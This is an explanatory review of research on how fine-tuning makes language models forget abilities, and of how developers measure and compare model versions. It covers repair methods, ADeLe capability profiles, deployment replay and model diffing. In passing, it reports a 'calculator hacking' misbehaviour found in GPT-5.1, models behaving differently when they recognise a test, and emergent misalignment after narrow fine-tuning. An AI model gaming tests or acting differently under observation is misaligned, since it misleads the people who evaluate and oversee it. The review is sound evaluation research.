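Harmon and colleagues present their results as reassuring, while Thede and colleagues warn of damage that standard tests miss. They differ mainly because they tested different things. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning. CapTrack also found fairly modest losses in those subjects for many models. Its worst results were in languages, default behaviour and long conversations, which multiple-choice questions in English barely test.

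The two studies also differed in their models and training. Many of the models in Harmon and colleagues' study came from the original developers, who had tuned the training themselves. Several began as base models that had never learned to follow instructions, so they had a lot to gain from further training. CapTrack started with finished models and applied one fixed recipe to all of them, as a company might if it had no time to adjust the training for each model. Harmon and colleagues also found large losses after heavy, narrow training, such as the 17.7% for Nemotron Code Reasoning.

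CapTrack and Harmon and colleagues calculate percentage losses differently. If a model scores 40 before training and 36 afterwards, CapTrack records a loss of 10%, which it classes as moderate to major. The same four-point fall from a score of 80 is a loss of 5%. Relative changes therefore make strong models look steadier than weak ones. Harmon and colleagues count lost items as a share of the whole test and report gains separately. A model that lost 8% of items and gained 11% would show moderate forgetting in their study and an improvement in CapTrack.

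CapTrack can miss the losses that Harmon and colleagues set out to find, because it still averages the results for each ability. If a model lost 120 items and gained 120 others, its score would not change. Harmon and colleagues' method would catch those 120 losses, but their benchmarks include nothing like CapTrack's mathematics problems in ten other languages. Applying their item counts to CapTrack's tests would catch losses on those problems too, and would show how many of the abilities that appear stable in CapTrack combine losses with gains.

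## Whether a lost ability is erased, and whether the loss can be avoided

When a fine-tuned model gets worse at translation, its weights may no longer support the skill (erasure), or it may still have the skill but not use it in response to an ordinary request (suppression). The user gets a bad translation either way, but another prompt or a small repair can bring back a suppressed ability, while restoring an erased one takes much more work. Suppression is a problem if the developer wanted the model to lose an ability, such as writing malware, because users may find a way to bring it back.

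### Mistaking one task for another

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, a 2023 paper by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, argues that fine-tuning shifts which task a model infers from a prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics might treat a French sentence about prices as a math problem, although it could still translate the sentence. A different prompt can then restore the ability.

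A formula used by Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, expresses much the same idea:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task)

The sum runs over all the tasks the prompt could represent. Suppose the imaginary model from the first section still gets 70% of translations right when it treats the prompt as a translation request, but now does so for only 83% of translation prompts. If it gets the other 17% wrong, its score is 58% (0.83 × 0.70). It would get the same score if it treated every prompt as a translation request but translated only 58% correctly.

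### Evidence that would separate the two

Finding a prompt that restores the ability is good evidence that it was suppressed rather than erased, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was erased, since someone else may find one later.

Researchers can also test how easily a model relearns a lost ability. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on deliberately removing knowledge from models, describes a careful version of this test. The researchers fine-tune the model on paragraphs that discuss a subject without directly answering the test questions. If the model can then answer the questions, they conclude that the earlier training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Retraining on the questions themselves would be less convincing, because the model might learn the answers again.

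A third option is a probe, a small program that tries to read the information from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model can use it.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their own text, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt. Their internal representations of the unused rules barely changed until fine-tuning had continued for orders of magnitude more steps.

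The same thing happened in a model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. It had almost stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. When the researchers reintroduced French before then, the model recovered it immediately, but it relearned French much less readily if they waited longer.

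Luo and colleagues explain the difference in speed by how the weights move. A steady push from the training data moves them a distance proportional to η × t, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and t is the number of steps. Random variation between batches of examples moves them only in proportion to η × √t, because many of the random steps cancel out. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore

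time to suppression ∝ 1 / η

time to erasure ∝ 1 / η²

With a learning rate one fifth as large, suppression takes five times as many steps and erasure takes 25 times as many. Experiments in the artificial language fitted this pattern at three learning rates. The evidence for ordinary models is weaker. In open coding models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in limited cases. Their main experiments also narrowed what a model had already learned, whereas developers usually fine-tune to add something new.

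Forgetting can partly reverse without any retraining on the old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. The two groups had different sets of possible answers. They then taught it about new people, whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts had reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

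The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the model's internal representations towards the new answers. When they subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A developer who tested the model at its lowest point would have greatly overestimated the permanent damage.

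Recall of old facts also collapsed in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary language model. It recovered when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but never when they paired real products with their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, so the shift remains useful and training doesn't undo it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differed in other ways.

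Zheng, Cai and colleagues had already called losses of this general kind "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old one. Freezing the model's bottom layers during training substantially reduced the problem in four settings.

### Repairing the weights afterwards

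In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tried to repair damage from fine-tuning without further training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and ran nine unrelated benchmarks on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 results, 55 improved by at least three points and 30 fell by at least three. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse on at least one benchmark. The worst case was Qwen fine-tuned on medical questions, whose GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

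The repair assumes that the useful part of fine-tuning consists of a few large, organised changes, and that much of the damage comes from many small random ones. It has four steps:

1. For each matrix of weights, subtract the original values from the fine-tuned ones to get the change, Δ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to split Δ into simple patterns, each with a size s: Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …
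3. Estimate the level of noise from the median size, and drop every pattern below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Add the remaining patterns to the original weights.

Suppose a square matrix has seven patterns with sizes 40, 12, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The median is 2 and the threshold is about 5.7, so the repair keeps only the patterns of sizes 40 and 12. In one real matrix from the Llama model, it kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

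Abro and Tahir measure recovery on each damaged benchmark as

share recovered = (repaired score − fine-tuned score) / (original score − fine-tuned score)

The medical model's GSM8K score rose from 1.1% to 81.6%, a recovery of about 88%. Recovery averaged 81% across all 30 damaged results. The repaired models kept about 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on their target tasks. The repair also restored some safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on a test of pronouns had lowered the share of harmful requests Llama refused from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%.

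A much simpler method, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally, recovered 76% of the losses and raised the medical model's GSM8K score to 85.9%, higher than the more elaborate repair did. The elaborate repair kept more of the improvements on other benchmarks (73%, against 56%). But because averaging recovered the losses nearly as well, the elaborate repair's success at recovering abilities only modestly supports the theory about noise.

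The repair is also weak evidence that the fine-tuned models still had the abilities, because it uses the original weights. Fully restoring those weights would reverse any loss, even if fine-tuning had destroyed all of the model's abilities. However, Abro and Tahir do show that the harmful part of the change from fine-tuning is largely separable from the useful part.

The medical model's score on Math-500, a set of harder problems, is better evidence of suppression. It fell from 53.2% to 26.4%, but a model that still solves about a quarter of those problems has probably not lost grade-school arithmetic. The GSM8K prompt also included eight worked examples, while the Math-500 prompt had none, so much of the collapse on GSM8K may have been a failure to respond properly to prompts with worked examples.

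Palit and colleagues used almost the opposite method to restore old facts in OLMo 2. They removed only the largest pattern from each matrix's change, and most of the collapse disappeared. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. In their account, a large shared change hides old facts early in training, and small changes specific to each fact erode them later. The right repair may therefore depend on how long training has lasted and what the model has lost. Each method has been tried on only a few small models, and Abro and Tahir trained each of their models only once.

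### Letting the original model write the answer

A developer who still has the original model can also leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and use both models together. In the method that Tang and colleagues call SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model answers a question first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

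One set of models in the study had been fine-tuned to estimate the nutritional content of meals from descriptions in English. These models would give a carbohydrate estimate for "Hello, world!". When a prompt wasn't about food, they recognised this only 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the original models. With SFT-as-context the figure was 98.0%, and the nutritional estimates were almost as accurate as those of the fine-tuned models. Across 19 pairs of models for mathematics, coding and nutrition, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning on average and recovered 94.2% of the general ability lost.

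The original model supplied the general abilities in these results, so they don't show that the fine-tuned models had kept theirs. As a control, Tang and colleagues had the fine-tuned nutrition models write the final reply themselves, with their own answers as context. These models recognised only 17.9% of the prompts that weren't about food. SFT-as-context is a practical way round forgetting for a company that can afford to run two models for every question.

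### Learning from its own answers

Preventing the loss would be better than repairing it, but researchers disagree about its cause. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it didn't write. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, it learns from its own current answers. Idan Shenfeld, Howard Chen and their respective colleagues argue that on-policy training is what protects old abilities. One plausible reason is that a model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them may require smaller changes.

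Shenfeld and colleagues also developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses example answers in on-policy training. The model writes its own answer to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is also given the example answer, acts as the teacher. Training then moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reply that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from badly chosen settings. They reran several of the earlier comparisons and added SFT runs with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change in old abilities, in percentage points:

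| New task and model | SFT, higher learning rate | SFT, lower learning rate | On-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5-7B | +26.1 / −10.7 | +25.1 / −1.4 | +26.1 / −0.6 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |

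The on-policy method was SDFT in the first row and reinforcement learning in the others. In the first row, SDFT scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 more points of average performance elsewhere. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question.

SFT with a lower learning rate did at least as well as reinforcement learning on MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning still did better on MMLU with the smallest model, and it gained more on IFEval for about the same loss. These results refute the claim that SFT must cause severe forgetting, but on-policy training may still have a smaller advantage.

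Thede and colleagues' CapTrack results are some further evidence against the on-policy explanation. DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, even though it was also off-policy, since every model learned from the same prepared pairs of answers.

It is still unclear why a lower learning rate helps. In the tool experiment, the run that forgot less used one fifth of the learning rate and four times as many steps. By Luo and colleagues' reasoning, the steady movement of its weights would be 0.8 times as large as in the other run, and their random drift only 0.4 times as large. That would explain why the model kept more of its earlier abilities while learning almost as much. But Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the weights had moved between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. In at least one of Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the damage also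 began early in training, whereas the drift Luo and colleagues describe is slow.

The pattern of losses suggests that some of the lost ability is suppressed rather than erased. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests in which the model writes code, solutions or other free text, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to find out how much knowledge survives.

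### Choosing settings by what the model keeps

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing a model's training settings by the sum of two changes:

joint score = change on the new task + average change in old abilities

The tests covered nine existing abilities, including coding, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the settings with the best chemistry result gained 36.8 points in chemistry and lost 8.5 on the existing abilities, for a joint score (gain minus loss) of 28.3. The settings with the best joint score, 33.2, gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Instead of maximizing the joint score, a developer can limit the average loss and choose the settings with the largest gain within that limit.

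The joint score still averages the changes in old abilities, so when there are nine, a nine-point fall in one counts the same as a single point on the new task. In the chemistry model that the rule selected, IFEval fell by nine points and coding rose by almost six, but the average loss was only 1.4 points. A developer whose customers need the model to follow instructions exactly would do better to limit the loss in each ability separately.

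The rule also can't eliminate every trade-off. On US bar exam questions, the best SFT settings gained 23.3 points but lost an average of 9.9 points elsewhere, with a 19-point loss in mathematics. SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost an average of 5.4. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to three points, SFT gained only 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. Training with SDFT takes roughly 1.9 times the resources of SFT, and SDFT also caused severe forgetting under some settings.

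Testing nine abilities after every trial run takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller set. They tried all 84 groups of three on the chemistry runs. For both SFT and SDFT, 23 of the groups led to the same settings as the full nine. From these, they picked the group of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, which also led to the same settings as the full nine for tool use and the bar exam. Of the 23 groups, 20 came within one point of the best joint score on both of those tasks.

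This works because most of the nine abilities rose and fell together as the settings changed. In CapTrack, the median correlation between changes was only 0.21, but the two studies varied different things. Joshi and colleagues compared many settings for one model, and a learning rate that is far too high damages most abilities at once. CapTrack compared models from different families, which have different weak points, and covered many more kinds of behaviour.

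Three tests can therefore be enough to choose a learning rate but not to find every regression. Even the full set of nine didn't include translation or long conversations, so a developer who followed the rule could still release the imaginary model with both of its hidden losses. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign, such as the training loss or the movement of the weights, that would work without testing old abilities, but they didn't find one.

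### Merging and low-rank adaptation

Thede and colleagues tested two other ways to limit forgetting, using medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters) and legal data. In model merging, they combined each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to each matrix:

new weights = original weights + B × A

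LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose width, called the rank, limits how much the model can change. LoRA and merging both reduced forgetting, but they also reduced performance on legal tasks. In all three model families, raising the LoRA rank or giving the fine-tuned weights more influence in the merge improved the legal results but made forgetting worse. Replacing the legal training data with general data helped some abilities and hurt others.

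These results look less encouraging than those of Joshi and colleagues, but the two are compatible. A learning rate that is too high can destroy old abilities for almost no extra gain, and lowering it then sacrifices very little new learning. Once the settings are reasonable, keeping more of the old abilities may mean learning less, as it did with SFT on the bar exam. The reduction isn't always large, though. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, half-and-half averaging kept about 97% of the fine-tuned models' target accuracy, and LoRA reached about 95% of it.

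Most of this evidence comes from small models. Luo and colleagues and Palit and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Abro and Tahir used models with 3 to 4 billion. Joshi and colleagues used models with 1 to 14 billion and saw the same main pattern at 14 billion as at 7 billion, which makes it less likely that too little capacity alone explains forgetting. It is still unknown whether this pattern holds for the much larger models that leading companies sell, which go through many stages of training.

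## Capability profiles and comparisons between versions

Whatever the training method, someone has to measure which abilities the new version kept. A capability profile describes how well one model performs on each of several abilities, while a version comparison describes what changed between an old model and a new one. Finding out whether translation got worse, for example, requires a comparison, and finding out whether it is still good enough requires a profile of the new model.

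### How ADeLe builds a profile

The most detailed method for building profiles is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the difficulty of the items. ADeLe separates the two by placing items and models on the same scales, in five steps:

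1. Write a rubric for each of 18 scales, running from 0 (the item doesn't need this at all) to 5 and above.
2. Have a language model rate every item on every scale.
3. Run the model under test on the items, and plot its success rate against the level of each demand.
4. Reduce each curve to one ability score.
5. Train a small program to predict from the ratings whether the model will succeed on new items.

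Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, which make it harder for reasons unrelated to those abilities or areas of knowledge. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) could solve an item at a given level, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues haven't checked this rule on people.

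GPT-4o gave each of the 16,108 items, drawn from 20 benchmarks, 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. It had three examples to guide it at each level. For example, a puzzle that psychologists give to children asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This item might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model can fail a logic question because the text is long rather than because the logic is hard. Each curve therefore uses only items on which no other demand has a higher rating than the one being plotted. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 items. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of them right, and its fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is its ability score. The model should get about half of the items at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. If someone added hundreds of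 copies of the level 5 items to the test, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

### One item worked through

Suppose an item consists of a three-page clinic note and a question. The note gives a child's weight in pounds, a dose in milligrams per kilogram, the strength of a syrup and a great many irrelevant readings. The question is how many millilitres to give. These ratings and abilities are invented:

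| Scale | Item's demand | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 3 | 2.6 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 |
| Picking out relevant information | 2 | 3.8 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 2 | 4.0 |
| Each of the other 14 | 2 or less | 3.5 or more |

Attention is the only demand that exceeds the model's ability. If its attention curve has a slope of 1.5, the chance of success is roughly

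1 / (1 + e^(1.5 × (3 − 2.6))) ≈ 35%

Deleting the irrelevant readings lowers the attention demand to 1 and raises the chance of a correct answer to about 92%, although the arithmetic is the same. A plain score would record a failure at medical calculation, but the profile suggests that the model can calculate the dose and has trouble picking out the relevant information in the note. This one-curve version is a simplification, because ADeLe makes its predictions with a program that uses all the ratings together.

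The same comparison explains some puzzling real scores. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, though both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands 2, while the hard OlymMATH items demand around 4 or 5 on some reasoning scales. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, because GPQA demands less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

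Zhou and colleagues also argue that if this model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would barely change. A developer who tracked only GSM8K could miss a regression of that size. A capability profile would show it, as long as the test included enough hard items.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that the model got wrong. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

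Across 15 models, the average AUROC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the predictor's training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. On a new benchmark, the predictor would therefore misorder about one in four pairs made up of an item the model got right and an item it got wrong. But its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

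A Llama model fine-tuned to predict results from the questions did as well as the ADeLe predictor on familiar tasks, only slightly worse on new tasks (0.79), and worse still on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a GPU, whereas the ADeLe predictor took about four seconds per model on a CPU once GPT-4o had rated the items. The ADeLe predictor can also explain a predicted failure by identifying which demand is too high for the model.

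Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85, according to the ADeLe Team.

### What 14 benchmarks demand

The ratings can also be used without testing any model, to check whether a benchmark demands what its makers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its items had an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. Six of the 20 benchmarks didn't meet this standard on any scale. For the other 14, the ADeLe Team gives a validity percentage, which works out as

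validity = abilities both claimed and measured / abilities claimed or measured

SciBench, for example, claims five abilities and measures two of them and nothing else, so it gets 40%, the highest figure. Nine of the 14 get zero. Some of the results are:

| Benchmark | What its makers say it tests | What it measures by this standard | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of natural and applied sciences | 40% |
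| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, picking out relevant information | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences | 17% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention | 0% |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences | 0% |
| LSAT | Reasoning and reading comprehension | Everyday and social-science knowledge | 0% |
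| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

MedCalcBench is similar to the clinic note above. A model could improve its score by getting better at scanning patient records, without improving at medical arithmetic.

The benchmarks are not as bad as the zeros make them look. The standard requires demands to vary, so a benchmark whose items all needed level 4 logical reasoning would fail it, even though no model could score well on that benchmark without reasoning well. A benchmark with an average demand of 1.9 would also fail. Zhou and colleagues also had to translate each benchmark's stated purpose into their own 18 terms. The table is stronger evidence that many benchmarks mix abilities than that any particular benchmark is worthless.

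### Objections to ADeLe

ADeLe fixes its scales in advance, so it can't detect an ability that none of them measures. The ADeLe Team defends this by noting that factor analysis misses any ability that all models share or all lack. The team also thinks the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then test which ones help predict results. But that test can only show which scales to remove, so it wouldn't reveal a missing one.

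The items also have gaps. They are all in English, and Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones so that a language model could grade the answers reliably. The imaginary model from the first section lost ability in translation and long conversations, and these items would probably miss both losses. The profile is also less precise for some abilities than others. The curve for knowledge of applied sciences uses 7,023 items, while the curve for verbal expression uses only 290.

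Another objection is that a language model, GPT-4o, made the ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The five agreed with one another at 0.83 before they discussed their differences. That's reassuring, though independent raters would have been better. GPT-4o also helped to filter out faulty items. Perhaps partly for that reason, it was the most predictable of the 15 models tested, but Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable.

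The most practical problem is the study's age, since its newest models came out around the start of 2025. Even then, the strongest models scored above 5 on some abilities, and Zhou and colleagues could estimate those scores only by extending the curves beyond their hardest items. A profile of a current leading model would consist largely of scores extrapolated this way. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared and is asking other researchers to help extend the scales.

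### Finding weak spots in the results

Other methods derive the categories from the test items. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each item needs. It groups items with similar descriptions, then repeatedly splits the groups to form a tree with single items at the ends. It then searches from the top for groups in which the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

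These weak spots can guide further training. Zeng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on data generated to target these weaknesses, and its accuracy on MATH rose about 2.5 times as much as with general mathematics data. The method also exposed a fault in Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of items about sensitive communication, because many of those items were toxic requests and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

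EvalTree runs a statistical test on every group it visits and doesn't correct for the number of tests, so some of the weak spots it reports may be due to chance. A developer studying a regression could run the same search on the items that the old version got right and the new version got wrong, but would need to add that correction.

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) sorts 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks into hundreds of "skill-slices", each a set of items that need the same skill. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

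Both methods rearrange existing items, so they can't reveal a weakness that no item tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model to generate open-ended tasks for another. This revealed thousands of capabilities and failures, and people surveyed mostly agreed with the automatic scores. However, the search covers only the tasks the first model generates, so its coverage is hard to state. Categories can also come from psychology, as in Google DeepMind's protocol, or from a model's own concepts, as in the search for competency gaps.

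### Replaying real requests through both versions

Comparing the capability profiles of two versions reveals changes only on the scales in those profiles. Finding a change that nobody thought to test requires a broader sample of model behavior, and the most natural source is the requests users already make.

OpenAI calls its version of this "Deployment Simulation". The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one. It then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of failure and estimates how often each known kind will occur. After release, it measures the same behaviour in real use and compares the result with the forecast.

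*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method was right 92% of the time about whether errors would become more or less common. AlgeriaTech reports 54% for standard benchmarks, hardly better than guessing. It also reports that the replay of 1.3 million conversations uncovered a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, called "calculator hacking", that ordinary tests had missed.

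Written tests can't easily match the realism of replay. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the rate at which they suspected one was much closer to that of real use in replayed conversations than in written tests. The main difficulty with replay is simulating software tools. If the old model searched the web or edited a file, the replay has to imitate what the tool would have returned to the new model, and the imitation may be unrealistic.

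A replay also keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed. If a new version answers the first question badly, a real user might complain or give up, but the recorded user's next message still responds to the old answer. Replaying single answers could therefore miss a model that gradually loses track of instructions. Outsiders normally can't run this check because the conversations are private. OpenAI has studied whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

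### Having a model propose the differences

Nobody can read a million pairs of answers, so researchers have a language model look for patterns. The model might find a pattern in any two sets of text, so two studies test each proposed difference on fresh data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 WildChat prompts to two versions of a model. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar ones and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge, also a language model, then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each one, Kempf and colleagues report

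frequency = prompts where the behaviour differs / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the hypothesis names the right version / prompts where the behaviour differs

Researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found changes that Google hadn't documented. They confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change is clearly a regression, but extra tables could break a product that reads the answers aloud.

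They also tested models with a known change. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a Qwen model gave harmful advice more often than the original. The hypothesis describing this change was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the prompts, or about 17 of 500. A developer who looked only for common changes would have missed the most serious one. The method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

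A second model, Gemma, had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The method failed to detect this assumption because hardly any of the prompts were likely to bring it out. It did detect unintended damage, which is the more useful result for someone looking for regressions. The model gave shorter answers, invented more facts, and occasionally produced text that repeated or broke off.

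Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) apply stricter statistics in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by subject, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it for a single hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second model then scores new answers one at a time for how well they match the behaviour the hypothesis describes for each version, without being told which version wrote them. They count the difference as real if the scores separate the versions better than chance and the result survives a correction for the number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents.

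As a check, Pope and colleagues secretly told a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. The method identified the personality in every run, even though they excluded the prompts written to test for it. They then studied three real changes:

| Change to the model | Prompts about values and personality | Prompts asking for factual completions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 hypotheses confirmed | 25 of 50 |
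| Editing ten facts directly in the weights | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

The edits to ten facts had the strangest side effects. One of the facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model repeatedly mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about other subjects. It also described entertainers as politicians and was more willing to justify harm and deception. A conventional test that recorded only yes-or-no answers to statements about the model's values showed almost no change.

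The model trained to forget Harry Potter seemed unchanged on questions about values. On factual completions, it left more blanks and made more mistakes, though the effect was mild. The scores put a pair of answers, one from each version, in the right order about 59% of the time. If Pope and colleagues had used only the values questions, they would have found no side effects. When this kind of search finds no side effects, that result applies only to the kinds of prompts it uses.

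A confirmed hypothesis can also be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences in one long sentence, and the statistics show only that the whole sentence helps to tell the versions apart. Someone still has to check each part and decide whether it matters.

### Comparing the models' internal features

Researchers with access to both versions' weights can look for changes that don't appear in the models' answers. "Model diffing" originally meant this kind of comparison, though Kempf and colleagues also use the term for comparing answers. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), earlier work of the original kind helped explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

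The usual tool is a crosscoder. It resembles the sparse autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used to find untested concepts, but it learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature gets a separate strength for each model, and a simple measure of how far it belongs to the new version is

share = strength in new model / (strength in old model + strength in new model)

A feature with a strength of 0.1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one has a share of 0.9, and looks like one that fine-tuning added. A share near 0 suggests that the new model no longer represents the feature, which could be an early sign of an erased ability.

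The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on this for release decisions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that such measures are noisy, and that many features they assign to one model are shared by both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough for the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Both papers propose improved tools. The transcoder adapters, for instance, learn only the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, so every feature they find reflects a change.

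Even a perfect tool would find only changes in a model's representations, which may not affect its behavior. Such a tool is probably most useful for suggesting what to test. Kempf and colleagues think that access to Gemma's internals might have revealed its hidden assumption about users. A tester who suspected that assumption could have written prompts to expose it.

### Worse answers from an unchanged model

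A model's answers can also get worse without any new training. In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about quality. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that engineers had set up for very long ones. Starting on August 5, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this third fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

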